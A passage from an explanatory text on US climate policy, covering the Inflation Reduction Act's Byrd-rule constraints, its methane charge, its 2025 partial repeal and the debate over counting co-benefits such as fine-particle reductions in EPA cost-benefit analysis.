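Two weeks later, on 27 July, the two men announced that they had agreed on a bill after all. They left out most of the social programmes and kept the climate spending, lower drug prices for Medicare and a minimum tax on large corporations. The bill would raise more money than it spent, and they named it the Inflation Reduction Act. In return for her vote, Senator Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona then had a tax increase on investment managers removed and $4 billion for drought relief added.

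Manchin obtained concessions on fossil fuels. For ten years, the law barred the Interior Department from issuing offshore wind leases unless it had offered at least 60 million acres for oil and gas leasing in the previous year. A similar condition applied to wind and solar projects on federal land. The law also revived offshore oil and gas lease sales that the administration had cancelled or a court had blocked. Because companies pay for leases, these measures were easier to defend as budget policy.

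Manchin's other main demand was faster permits for pipelines and other energy projects. Permit rules mostly affect procedure rather than spending, so they were a poor fit for reconciliation. Schumer and other leaders promised him a separate bill by the end of September. Unlike the tobacco growers in 2004, who got their money without accepting regulation, Manchin had to vote for the climate law before he got what he had been promised in return. When he tried to attach the permitting measure to a temporary spending bill that September, he could not find 60 votes and withdrew it. In June 2023, Congress passed a debt-limit law that approved the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which he had championed, and made narrower changes to environmental reviews.

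The Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act by 51 to 50 on 7 August 2022, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's text by 220 to 207, and President Biden signed it on 16 August. The name "Inflation Reduction Act", which had helped win support for the bill, does not appear in the law. Dotson and Maghamfar (2023) explain in *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 2022* that Senator Lindsey Graham had it struck out under the Byrd rule because a title has no effect on the budget.

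IEA's *Inflation Reduction Act 2022* puts the law's energy and climate money at $369 billion. Most of it was tax credits with no overall spending limit, so the final cost would depend on how many people and companies claimed them. The EPA received about $41.5 billion, including $38.5 million for the refrigerant phase-down. Congress could fund the phase-down through reconciliation, but could not easily have created the regulation that way.

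### The methane charge

The law's clearest penalty for pollution was a charge on methane from oil and gas operations. Methane, the main component of natural gas, warms the climate about 28 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. The charge was the first that the federal government had imposed directly on greenhouse gas emissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act Methane Emissions Charge* (2026). Negotiators kept the charge almost unchanged from the House's 2021 bill.

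A facility could owe the charge only if it reported emissions equivalent to more than 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. It would then pay for methane above a second threshold, which for a production site was 0.2 percent of the gas it sent for sale. The rate was $900 per metric ton of methane for 2024, $1,200 for 2025 and $1,500 from 2026.

A production site that sells 500,000 tons of gas a year and emits 3,000 tons of methane would be subject to the charge, because its methane is equivalent to 84,000 tons of carbon dioxide. If we measure the gas by weight for simplicity, the site's threshold would be 1,000 tons of methane, and it would have to pay for the other 2,000. If its sales and emissions stayed the same, it would owe $1.8 million for 2024, $2.4 million for 2025 and $3 million for 2026.

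Suppose the owner could repair leaks that release 1,200 of those tons for $700 a ton, but would have to spend $2,000 a ton to stop the remaining 800. At the 2026 rate, the owner would save money by making the cheaper repairs and paying the charge on the rest. A ban on all methane above the threshold would force the owner to stop the remaining 800 tons too.

| | Methane cut | Cost of repairs | Paid to the government |
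|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of $1,500 a ton | 1,200 tons | $0.84 million | $1.20 million |
| Ban above the threshold | 2,000 tons | $2.44 million | none |

In this example the ban would cut more methane but raise no revenue, so it would fail the first Byrd test. A fine for violations would raise some revenue, but opponents could argue that the money was incidental to the ban. The charge worked entirely by making companies pay the government, and the Congressional Budget Office expected it to raise $6.35 billion by 2031. That was far less than the minimum wage's effect on the deficit, but the charge also affected far fewer people and let companies keep emitting if they paid.

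Congress could also include rules that determined how much companies owed. The law required the EPA to revise its methane-reporting rules so that companies used measured data, after studies found the industry's emissions were much higher than official estimates. Senators would have had trouble passing this requirement through reconciliation by itself, but they could include it because the amount of the methane charge depended on it.

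Limits and offsets narrowed the charge. A company could use emissions below the threshold at one facility to offset emissions above it at another. If the owner in the example had a second facility 500 tons below its threshold, the 2026 bill without any repairs would fall from $3 million to $2.25 million. In 2024 the EPA estimated that the limits and offsets together would reduce the number of facilities owing money from 2,112 to about 364. The emissions still subject to the charge were about 0.3 percent of the national total. The law also offered $1.55 billion for monitoring and reducing methane, which gave companies some help with the repairs.

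Companies could avoid the charge by complying with the EPA's methane regulations, once those were in force in all states and at least as effective as the version the agency proposed in 2021. That gave the industry a reason to accept strong regulations and states a reason to carry them out. In 2025 Congress postponed the charge until 2034.

### Did the law confirm the EPA's authority?

The Inflation Reduction Act added seven sections to the Clean Air Act. They included the methane charge, $3 billion to clean up ports, $27 billion for clean-energy finance and $5 billion for state and local climate plans. Each section defined greenhouse gases as "the air pollutants" carbon dioxide, methane and four other gases or groups of gases.

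The Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* in 2007 that greenhouse gases met the Clean Air Act's general definition of an air pollutant, but some justices thought that decision was wrong. In June 2022, the Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* that the agency could not use section 111 of the Act, which covers power plants and other industrial sources, to move the country's electricity generation away from coal. Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act hoped its wording would protect the EPA from further challenges.

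Dotson and Maghamfar, who worked on the legislation as lawyers for congressional committees, describe how the Byrd rule influenced its definition of "greenhouse gas". The House bill had used the term without defining it in most places. During the Senate review, people asked whether it might include substances such as water vapour, which also traps heat. Drafters first borrowed a definition from the Clean Air Act's section on renewable fuels, but some negotiators worried that this would let the EPA regulate gases without first finding that they were dangerous. The final text listed the gases separately in each new section. The parliamentarian could accept these definitions because they determined how the EPA would spend the money.

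Another provision offered the EPA $45 million to use eight existing parts of the Clean Air Act against greenhouse gases. A majority of senators voted to keep it, but the parliamentarian then advised that it was too broad, and Graham had it removed. It was the only Clean Air Act provision that the Senate struck under the Byrd rule, partly because the drafters had written the others with the rule in mind.

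Dotson and Maghamfar argue that the surviving text confirms the EPA's authority over greenhouse gases. Besides the definitions, they cite $18 million for the agency to ensure emissions cuts through its "existing authorities", and $5 million to help states adopt California's greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. When Congress has funded a specific activity that depended on an agency's interpretation of its powers, courts have sometimes found that Congress approved that interpretation. They also point out that because Congress put the new sections in the Clean Air Act, the act's existing rules on enforcement and citizens' lawsuits apply to them. Those rules might not have survived the Byrd rule if Congress had tried to re-enact them.

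Jonathan Adler, a law professor, had rejected the broader claim in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why the IRA Does Not "Grant" the EPA "Broad Authority"*, published soon after the law passed. He argued that Congress had left the Clean Air Act's general definition of an air pollutant unchanged, and that each new definition applied only to its own section. He also argued that the definitions did not address *West Virginia*, because that case concerned how the EPA could regulate carbon dioxide, not whether it was a pollutant. Future challengers could accept that greenhouse gases were pollutants and still argue that a particular regulation exceeded the EPA's authority.

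Adler has the stronger argument about the definitions. Even Dotson and Maghamfar accept that the law did not add power to regulate vehicle emissions or directly address the ruling in *West Virginia*. A provision's supporters also have a harder time persuading a judge that it settles a dispute about regulatory power if they have told the parliamentarian that its wording merely controls spending.

The methane charge better supports the EPA's position. Its exemption refers to section 111 regulations for both new and existing oil and gas facilities, and it would make little sense if section 111 did not allow the agency to regulate their methane. But the exemption is not a general endorsement of climate regulation. Frank Pallone, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said Congress wanted the EPA to read its powers broadly, but the Congressional Record published his statement a week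 after Biden signed the law.

The Byrd rule prevented Congress from adding most kinds of regulation to the law, so Dotson and Maghamfar warn against reading it as a decision to replace regulation with subsidies. They and Adler agree that the subsidies could help the EPA indirectly. The agency often has to show that a pollution limit is affordable and that the technology works, and cheaper clean technology would make stricter limits easier to defend in court. That benefit depended on the subsidies lasting, and Congress repealed many of them in 2025.

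## Did the Inflation Reduction Act's economic framing protect its climate provisions?

In July 2025, less than three years after the Inflation Reduction Act became law, Congress ended or shortened many of its largest climate subsidies. Supporters had presented the law as a source of jobs, factories and lower bills, and they expected the people and companies who received its subsidies to defend it whichever party held power.

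### A law meant to create its own defenders

Political scientists call it policy feedback when a policy creates supporters who then protect it. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, point out that voters can reward politicians for a project only if they notice it and know who was responsible. Companies already know which subsidies they receive and can lobby to keep them.

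Democrats had the Affordable Care Act in mind, according to Heatmap's *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed*. That law was unpopular until Republicans tried to repeal it and people realised what they would lose. The Inflation Reduction Act offered larger tax credits for projects in areas that depended on fossil fuels, many of which voted Republican. Cheap land and active state development agencies also drew factories to Republican states.

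*See How The Inflation Reduction Act Is Affecting Your Community* (Kommenda, Osaka and Muyskens, 2024) found that by October 2024, districts that favoured Trump in 2020 had received three times as much clean-energy and manufacturing investment as districts that favoured Biden. Some Republicans had already begun to defend the subsidies. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson to warn against "prematurely repealing" the credits (Bloomberg Law, *House Republicans Tell Johnson Not to Repeal Climate Law*, 2024), though their letter also called the law "deeply flawed" (House Republicans, 2024).

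In March 2025, a second letter, from 21 House Republicans (2025), went to the chairman of the House's tax-writing committee. They praised "energy dominance" and domestic manufacturing, and mentioned neither climate change nor the Inflation Reduction Act. Four Senate Republicans (2025) cautioned against "full-scale repeal" the following month. The letters show that Republicans could defend the credits in economic terms, but no signer promised to vote against a bill that ended them. *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans* (Brugger, 2025) reports that Buddy Carter of Georgia, who had often promoted a $7.6 billion Hyundai plant in his state, said keeping the credits was "not a red line" for him.

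### The votes of 2025

Republicans needed savings to help pay for extending the 2017 tax cuts. Repealing the clean-energy credits would provide them, just as cuts to the Prevention and Public Health Fund had helped pay for earlier bills. Analysts now thought the credits could cost three times the original estimate of $369 billion as more companies claimed them, which increased the amount Congress could save by repealing them.

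In May, a few conservatives blocked the bill in the House Budget Committee because it let wind and solar subsidies continue for too long. It passed the committee by 17 to 16 after leaders agreed to deeper cuts, according to Utility Dive. The full House then approved it by 215 to 214. Grist reports that 20 of the 21 Republicans who signed the March letter voted for it. The exception was Andrew Garbarino of New York, who had organised the letters and said he had fallen asleep, according to the campaign group Evergreen Action.

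Thirteen Republicans had warned that even the milder original text could "provoke an energy crisis". Most of them voted for the stricter version, according to The Hill's *House moderates accept sledgehammer approach to green energy tax credits*. Several then asked the Senate to soften it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) identifies the two House Republicans who opposed the final bill in July as Thomas Massie and Brian Fitzpatrick, neither of whom had signed the March letter.

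The conservatives got their way because they were willing to block the bill, while the credits' defenders were not. A Republican who voted against the bill to save a battery factory would also have voted against the party's tax cuts. Senators who wanted FDA regulation of tobacco faced a similar choice in 2004.

A few senators bargained more successfully. The Senate's draft included a new excise tax on wind and solar projects. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, with Joni Ernst and Chuck Grassley of Iowa, a major producer of wind power, negotiated its removal, according to Fortune (2025). They also won full credits for projects that started construction within a year. E&E News' *Last-gasp megabill negotiations eased assault on renewables* reports that John Curtis of Utah claimed credit for restoring the construction-start rule.

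These senators had leverage because Republicans could lose only three votes and still pass the bill, and three of their colleagues opposed it. Murkowski voted for it. Of the four senators who had signed the April letter, only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, and he said he objected to cuts in Medicaid and food assistance.

### What Congress ended and what it kept

The table shows the main changes and how they were expected to affect federal deficits through 2033 or 2034. It combines figures from the two parts of the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025).

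| Credit | What the 2025 law did | Effect on deficits |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Ended it for vehicles acquired after September 2025 | −$190 billion |
| New clean power plants | Required wind and solar projects to start construction by 4 July 2026 or produce power by the end of 2027; gave other clean sources until the end of 2032 to start construction | −$152 billion |
| Home solar panels and efficiency improvements | Ended it after 2025 | −$99 billion |
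| Clean-energy manufacturing | Ended it sooner for wind parts and critical minerals; added metallurgical coal | −$49 billion |
| Hydrogen | Moved the deadline for starting construction forward by five years | −$6 billion |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept it, with limits on foreign ties | none |
| Carbon capture | Kept it and paid more for reused carbon | +$11 billion |
| Clean fuels | Extended it from 2027 to 2029, with a lower maximum for aviation fuel | +$26 billion |

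The electric-vehicle credits ended less than three months after the repeal law passed, even though they gave many people a large and visible benefit. In 2023, nearly 488,000 people claimed the credit for new vehicles, worth an average of $6,709, according to the Congressional Research Service. But unlike people insured under the Affordable Care Act, people who had already bought a car had nothing to lose from repeal, and many future buyers did not yet know they would want one. Electric-vehicle and battery companies had a clearer reason to object. Twenty-two of them met with nearly four dozen congressional offices in March 2025, but they could not save the vehicle credits.

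Biofuel producers did better. Representative Dusty Johnson of South Dakota told Brugger that some Midwestern Republicans had firm limits on what they would accept but did not announce them publicly. Midwestern members had also defended ethanol credits in 2023. In 2025 Congress extended the clean-fuel credit but made it less useful as a climate measure, because the government could no longer count emissions from indirect changes in land use, such as farmers clearing land elsewhere to replace crops used for fuel. The Congressional Research Service warns that this change could raise agricultural emissions.

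Many of the surviving subsidies already had strong constituencies before 2022. Carbon-capture and biofuel credits existed before the Inflation Reduction Act, and so did the nuclear plants whose owners it subsidized. The manufacturing credit is better evidence that the law created defenders, because it was new in 2022 and kept about half of its expected value. But a Republican Congress might have wanted to support domestic factories anyway. Wind and solar power had received federal credits for decades and had powerful Republican supporters, yet Congress cut their subsidies sharply.

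The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?* concludes that the 2025 law "gutted" the grant and loan programmes. Congress kept the methane charge in the statute but postponed it until 2034, so it gives oil and gas companies little immediate reason to cut emissions.

### The parliamentarian's June rulings

Republicans also wanted to remove the legal authority for some of the grant programmes. In June 2025 the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised that they could use reconciliation to take back money that agencies had not legally committed, but not to repeal the programmes' authorizations (Picon, 2025, *Parliamentarian rules against IRA, permitting provisions in megabill*).

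The ruling is consistent with Democrats' use of reconciliation to create these programmes in 2022, because the authorizing text then determined how agencies would spend new money. Once Congress takes that money back, deleting the text saves little or nothing, so the deletion has difficulty passing the Byrd rule.

An unfunded programme does nothing for the climate, but if its legal authorization survives, a later Congress can fund it again without first finding 60 votes to recreate it. Picon notes that repealing the authorizations would have made the programmes much harder to restore.

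MacDonough also advised that Republicans could not use reconciliation to repeal the EPA's tailpipe standards for cars from model year 2027 onwards. Picon suggests this was probably because repeal would not directly affect the budget. Reconciliation therefore protected a regulation more than it protected the Inflation Reduction Act's subsidies, although an agency can still try to repeal its own regulation.

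### Did voters know where the money came from?

Gazmararian and colleagues surveyed 5,026 American adults in 2024 and compared their locations with those of new clean-energy projects. Only 27 percent said they had seen a new project in their community in the past year. Within a state, the 20 percent of respondents who lived nearest to projects were only six or seven percentage points more likely to notice one than the 20 percent who lived farthest away.

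People who lived near new projects were no more likely to credit Biden than people who lived farther away. The survey could have missed a small effect, but it ruled out one larger than about seven percentage points. Overall, 49 percent of respondents thought their governor was at least partly responsible for new projects, and 41 percent thought Biden was, according to DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*.

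Gazmararian and colleagues collected public statements about 327 clean-energy factories and found that governors had commented on about two-thirds of them, compared with about half for the Biden administration. Administration officials mentioned the 2021 infrastructure law, which had passed with votes from both parties, more often than the Inflation Reduction Act. They may have worried that naming the Inflation Reduction Act would make projects controversial in Republican areas.

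The jobs message could obscure both the law's role in a project and the project's climate purpose. Gazmararian told Heatmap that when he visited Weirton, West Virginia, where a battery factory was being built on the site of an old steel mill, nobody he met knew that the Inflation Reduction Act had played a part. Residents also thought of the factory as a way to support the electricity grid rather than as a climate project. That description may have made the factory more acceptable, but it gave residents little reason to defend a climate law.

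### Did local investment change votes or opinions?

Investment from the Inflation Reduction Act seems to have had little effect on the 2024 election. The Kleinman Center found no increase in support for Kamala Harris in counties that received clean-energy factories, compared with similar counties that did not. A preprint, *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026), looked at elections for President, Congress and governor and found no consistent reward or punishment from voters.

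*Industrial Policy Projects Boosted Harris and Hurt Trump in the 2024 Election*, by the Center for American Progress, found that Harris gained very slightly from projects funded by the Inflation Reduction Act, the infrastructure law and a semiconductor law. In a county with four projects, the median number, her share of the vote was about 0.11 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Pike argues that such investment wins votes mainly in places at risk of losing industry, so national averages could hide some local gains.

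Opinions about energy policy may have changed more than votes. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir 2026) examines the law's bonus credits for areas that depended on fossil fuels. It compares areas with similar levels of fossil-fuel employment, among which only those with unemployment at or above the national average qualified for the bonus. After the law passed, support for state renewable-energy requirements rose by five percentage points in the qualifying areas relative to the others. Among Republicans who did not identify strongly with their party, it rose by 10.5 points from about 50 percent.

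This doesn't contradict the survey by Gazmararian and colleagues, because people can come to like renewable energy without crediting Biden for it. Balkir also found that construction wages rose by 7 percent in the areas with the bonus, which may explain some of the support. But the survey question concerned state requirements rather than federal tax credits, and people who support a policy may not press their member of Congress to vote for it.

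Balkir's results on investment help estimate how repeal will affect emissions. The bonus raised the investment credit from 30 to 40 percent of a project's cost and reduced the overall cost of using the equipment by an estimated 18 percent. Areas with the bonus had 33 percent more renewable capacity than similar areas without it. After accounting for projects that companies had already planned, the increase was 11 percent. Dividing 11 by 18 gives an elasticity of about 0.6, meaning each 1 percent reduction in cost led to about 0.6 percent more investment.

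If the main credits worked similarly, many wind and solar projects will go ahead without them, and emissions will rise by less than might be expected from the lost subsidies, though the rise could still be substantial. Rhodium Group's *House-passed “One Big Beautiful Bill Act” Deepens Cuts to Clean Energy* describes the House version as "effective repeal of the most impactful energy tax credits", though the Senate later softened it. The Center on Global Energy Policy expects renewable power to grow more slowly once the wind and solar subsidies end.

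### Failure, bad timing or partial success?

Some of the law's defenders think the benefits arrived too late. The Center for American Progress points out that thousands of projects had yet to begin, and that finished projects might have a larger political effect than announcements. But Gazmararian and colleagues found that even operating factories did not lead nearby residents to give Biden more credit.

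The Kleinman Center also doubts that passing the law earlier would have helped. It studied Ford battery plants in Michigan and Kentucky, which had both been trying for decades to attract car makers to the sites. Ford announced the Kentucky plant before the Inflation Reduction Act existed. Local leaders mostly credited state money. Union leaders in the construction and electrical trades understood the federal role, but one had trouble persuading his members that the Trump administration would roll back policies that benefited them. The future factory workers could not organise because many had not been hired yet. Opponents already lived nearby, and in 2024 they replaced three members of a Michigan township board who had supported the plant.

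Others see partial success. Slow Boring's *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it* counts it as a significant achievement that the law did not provoke a backlash like the Tea Party protests of 2009. By that standard the economic framing worked, since the subsidies imposed few visible costs on voters. The framing also made it easier for Republicans to ask for changes to the 2025 bill. But avoiding a backlash did not create enough active support to stop repeal, and the technologies that kept their subsidies were mostly ones Republicans already liked.

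Gazmararian thinks sharing credit with governors and companies could still make climate policy more durable by making it less partisan. He argues that unions and civic groups would also have to explain the federal role to local people. Most of the organising around the law focused on its grants, whose recipients were often already likely to vote for Democrats.

The way Congress passed the law also limited how much any framing could protect it. Democrats created the credits in 2022 and Republicans cut them in 2025, each without a vote from the other party and with the Vice President breaking a tie in the Senate. Bipartisan support in 2022 would not have removed the risk entirely, because a later majority can use reconciliation to cut spending regardless of how Congress first approved it. The refrigerant limits that Congress passed in 2020 are harder to repeal through reconciliation, because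 doing so would probably violate the same budget rule that protected the tailpipe standards.

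## Can a climate rule be justified by the other pollution it cuts?

In June 2025 the Senate's budget rules stopped Republicans from using reconciliation to repeal the EPA's tailpipe standards. In February 2026 the EPA itself repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. A month earlier, it had stopped putting a money value on the health gains from reducing fine particles and ozone. That matters for climate policy because regulators have often defended limits on carbon, mercury and other pollutants by pointing to the fine particles those limits also remove.

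### How regulators weigh a rule

President Reagan ordered agencies to show that a regulation's benefits outweighed its costs, and President Clinton changed the test to whether the benefits "justify" the costs. For each major rule, usually one with an effect of at least $100 million in a year, an agency publishes a regulatory impact analysis. Its economists forecast what would happen with and without the rule, put a money value on as many of the differences as they can, and subtract the costs.

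Analysts value lives by what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $80 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $8 million to prevent one expected death.

A co-benefit is a gain other than the one a rule is aimed at. Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, give the example of the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, which Congress adopted in 1974 to save fuel and which also reduced road deaths. Rules can also cause unintended harm, as when a limit on overfishing increased air pollution from plants that process fishmeal.

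Coal contains both mercury and sulphur. The equipment that power plants install to remove mercury and other toxic pollutants also captures sulphur dioxide and soot, according to an EPA fact sheet (2015). Sulphur dioxide forms fine particles in the air, so capturing it reduces the amount that people downwind breathe. Carbon limits have a similar effect if a utility responds by burning gas instead of coal. But cutting other pollutants doesn't always cut carbon dioxide. A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide but can slightly increase carbon dioxide emissions, because it takes energy to run.

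### The 2011 mercury rule

The Mercury and Air Toxics Standards limited toxic emissions from coal- and oil-fired power plants. The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2011) forecast that the rule would cut the plants' mercury emissions from 28.7 tons a year to 8.8, and their sulphur dioxide emissions from 3.4 million tons to 2.1 million, at a cost of $9.6 billion a year.

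The EPA could put a money value on only one of mercury's harms, the lower IQ of children whose mothers eat freshwater fish caught for recreation. It expected the rule to prevent the loss of about 511 IQ points a year nationwide. It valued those points at $4 million to $6 million, or roughly $8,000 to $12,000 each, based on lost future earnings. The estimate left out fish bought in shops, possible effects on the heart, and all the other toxic pollutants, including arsenic and lead.

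The benefits from reducing particle pollution were thousands of times larger. The rule would prevent an estimated 4,200 early deaths a year based on one long-term study of air pollution and death rates, or 11,000 based on another. Preventing those deaths accounted for more than 90 percent of the total benefits, while the small reduction in carbon dioxide added about $360 million.

| Benefits counted | Yearly benefits | Yearly costs | Net result |
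|---|---|---|---|
| Measured harm from mercury | $0.004–0.006 billion | $9.6 billion | −$9.6 billion |
| All measured effects | $37–90 billion | $9.6 billion | +$27 billion to +$80 billion |

Both rows use the same rule, power plants and forecasts. The favourable result would reverse only if the EPA had overestimated the benefits almost fourfold, even at the low end of its range. For the unfavourable result to reverse, the toxic harms the agency couldn't measure would have to be worth at least 1,600 times as much as the one it could measure.

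### What the Supreme Court left open

In the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments, Congress treated power plants differently from other sources of toxic pollution. The law's other limits on power plants were likely to reduce their toxic emissions as a side effect. Congress took this co-benefit into account by telling the EPA to study the remaining danger and regulate only if regulation was "appropriate and necessary".

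The EPA decided that regulating toxic pollutants was appropriate without considering the cost. Twenty-three states and several industry groups sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 against the agency in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it was not rational to impose billions of dollars in costs "in return for a few dollars in health or environmental benefits". He noted that the costs were 1,600 to 2,400 times the measured benefits of reducing those pollutants.

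The Court did not decide whether the particle benefits counted. The EPA had conceded that its impact analysis "played no role" in the decision to regulate, so the majority only had to rule that the agency could not ignore cost. *The Supreme Court Holds Unlawful EPA's Mercury and Air Toxics Standards*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the Court did not prescribe a type of cost analysis or limit the EPA to the benefits of cutting toxic pollutants. Grossman (2015) wrote in *Michigan v. EPA* that the ruling required reasonable attention to cost but not necessarily a comparison in dollars.

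Both sides could use Scalia's opinion. He compared billions of dollars in costs with "a few dollars" in benefits, leaving out the benefits of cutting particle pollution. But he also wrote that "any disadvantage could be termed a cost", including harm to health from the pollution controls themselves. If an agency must count a rule's unintended harms, it is hard to explain why it should ignore the unintended benefits.

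### Reversal and restoration

The EPA considered cost and confirmed its finding in 2016. The Trump administration withdrew the finding in May 2020 but left the emission limits in force. To reach the opposite conclusion, the agency reused its 2011 estimates but argued in *Compliance Cost, HAP Benefits, and Ancillary Co-Pollutant Benefits* (2020) that only the benefits of cutting toxic pollutants were relevant to the finding. The memo also listed the benefits of cutting particle and carbon pollution, $33 billion to $90 billion a year, because White House guidelines required a full account.

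By then the rule had cost less than the EPA forecast. One consultancy estimated that power companies had spent about $2 billion a year in the first years. The EPA's forecast was "likely much too high", according to *EPA air reg's price tag* (Reilly, 2021). But $2 billion is more than 300 times the measured mercury benefit. Even at the lower cost, the finding could not be justified if the EPA ignored particles and gave little weight to the harms it could not measure.

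In June 2020 the EPA proposed applying a similar distinction to all its important Clean Air Act rules. Each analysis would still count every benefit, but it would also have to include a second summary of only the benefits that the relevant part of the law was meant to achieve. Opponents of a rule could then quote an official figure that left out the co-benefits. The agency adopted the requirement in December 2020, and the Biden administration rescinded it in May 2021.

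The Biden administration restored the mercury finding in 2023. It relied mainly on the dangers of the toxic pollutants themselves, including those it could not express in dollars, and used the full cost-benefit comparison as a second argument. That made the finding less dependent on whether a later administration counted the benefits of reducing particle pollution.

### The same sum for the Clean Power Plan

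The Clean Power Plan of 2015 set carbon limits for existing power plants. The EPA estimated that in 2030 the plan would cost $8.4 billion and bring $20 billion in climate benefits and $14 billion to $34 billion in health benefits, mostly from fewer particles and less ozone. Either kind of benefit alone would have exceeded the cost, the climate benefits by almost $12 billion and the health benefits by more than $5 billion.

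However, the climate figure included damage worldwide. If a tenth of that damage fell inside the United States, counting only domestic damage would reduce the climate benefit to $2 billion. The plan's benefits would then have exceeded its costs only if the health benefits were included. The Trump administration began counting only domestic climate damage when it proposed repealing the plan in 2017. When it issued a weaker replacement in 2019, it published one table of costs and benefits with the health effects and another without them.

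The Clean Power Plan never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016. The Court's later ruling in *West Virginia v. EPA* concerned the agency's legal authority, so larger net benefits would not have saved the plan.

### The case for counting every effect

Cost-benefit analysis is meant to show whether a rule leaves society better off. Someone who avoids a fatal heart attack gains just as much whether the regulator was targeting particles or mercury. Aldy and colleagues therefore call co-benefits "simply a semantic category of benefits". In its 2003 guidance, the White House likewise told agencies to add a rule's side effects, good and bad, to its direct benefits and costs.

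The question applies to many rules besides the mercury standards. Aldy and colleagues examined 48 major air rules from 1997 to 2019 for which the EPA had estimated at least some benefits in dollars. On average, co-benefits made up 46 percent of the measured benefits, and 96 percent of co-benefits came from reducing fine particles. Half of the rules would have failed the cost-benefit test without co-benefits. Rules against toxic pollutants depended on them most, while all 16 rules aimed at particles passed on their direct benefits alone.

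These figures partly reflect what is easy to measure. Economists have well-established methods for valuing deaths from fine particles, but not for valuing many toxic harms. Once the particle benefits exceed the costs, an agency also has little reason to measure the other benefits. So a rule that seems to depend on co-benefits may have large direct benefits that nobody has estimated.

Aldy and colleagues also found that the Trump administration was inconsistent. It dismissed particle benefits in the mercury decision, but counted changes in traffic deaths and congestion when it loosened car standards in 2020. It also used a co-benefit as a reason for less regulation when it proposed dropping separate methane limits for oil and gas operations because limits on other gases already reduced methane.

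### The critics' best arguments

Some critics accept that reducing particles is good for people but think the EPA should regulate particles directly. Dudley (2012), of George Washington University, questioned the mercury rule's claimed benefits before a Senate committee. In an article the same year, she argued that targeting particles directly would reduce them more cheaply than using a law on toxic pollutants.

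Suppose a mercury rule costs $100 million and removes 10 units of mercury and 6 of particles. A particle rule might remove the same 6 units of particles for $70 million, but only 2 units of mercury. It would save $30 million but remove 8 fewer units of mercury. Aldy and colleagues show in a general model that such savings mean a smaller reduction in the pollutant the original rule targets. The particle rule is therefore better only if removing those 8 units of mercury is worth less than $30 million.

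For the actual mercury rule, the measured value was so small that Dudley's alternative might well have been better, unless the unmeasured toxic harms were large. But her argument works only if a regulator adopts the alternative. The EPA proposed in April 2020 not to tighten its national standard for fine particles, a few weeks before it withdrew the mercury finding.

Another objection is double counting. The EPA already has rules that limit particles, and it must not credit a new rule with reductions that an older one would have produced anyway. This could happen under the 1990 cap on sulphur dioxide. If the cap is binding and a mercury rule forces one plant to install a scrubber that removes 10,000 tons, the plant can sell 10,000 allowances to another plant, which then emits 10,000 tons more. Total emissions do not change, so the new rule has no particle benefit. If emissions are already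 below the cap and nobody needs the allowances, the reduction is real.

Analysts can avoid double counting by assuming full compliance with existing rules, as the EPA's guidelines require, and by allowing for how companies will adjust. The risk of double counting is therefore a good reason to check a particular estimate, but not to exclude co-benefits altogether. By 2012, allowances under the 1990 programme were almost worthless, which suggests its cap was no longer forcing many plants to cut emissions.

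The critics have a stronger point about places where the air already meets the national standard. In 2011 the standard for fine particles was 15 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over a year. Of the deaths that the EPA expected the mercury rule to prevent, 11 percent were in areas at or above 10 micrograms, so at least 89 percent were in areas that already met the standard. Leaving out those deaths would cut the estimated value of lives saved from $34 billion to less than $4 billion based on one study, and from $87 billion to at most $9.6 billion based on the other. The rule's benefits would then be less than its costs or, at best, roughly equal to them.

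The EPA replied in 2011 that it does not set air standards at a level of zero risk, and that newer studies of cleaner air still found strong links between particles and deaths. That is a good reason to count some benefit below the standard. But the agency acknowledged that it had less confidence in its estimates for air cleaner than the two underlying studies had measured. The lowest levels measured were 7.5 micrograms in one study and 10 in the other. About 73 percent of the prevented deaths were in areas at or above 7.5 micrograms, but only 11 percent were in areas at or above 10. The larger estimate of prevented deaths came from the study with the minimum of 10, so it relied heavily on applying that study's results to cleaner air than it had covered.

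The legal objection is that counting particle benefits could let the EPA avoid limits Congress placed on its power to regulate particles. Congress created a separate process for setting national particle standards, but if particle benefits can justify a rule under any part of the Clean Air Act, the EPA could use a section on toxic pollutants mainly to reduce particles. A version of this argument appears in the 2020 memo, which describes particle benefits as "outside the direct regulatory focus" of the section on toxics.

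This objection concerns the EPA's authority rather than the value of cleaner air, since a rule can be good for society and still be illegal. Economists have the better argument about what belongs in a cost-benefit analysis, but that does not settle what Congress meant by "appropriate". The critics' position would be more convincing if they also excluded unintended costs on the same grounds.

### The changes of 2026

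On 12 January 2026 the EPA published its analysis of a rule for gas turbines at power plants and announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that the rule weakened pollution limits on the turbines.

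This went further than the 2020 mercury decision, in which the EPA estimated the particle benefits in dollars but declared them irrelevant to one legal finding. The agency now declined to put a dollar value on them, even for rules aimed directly at particles. Newsday reports that under President Biden, the EPA had calculated that a tighter particle standard could bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent.

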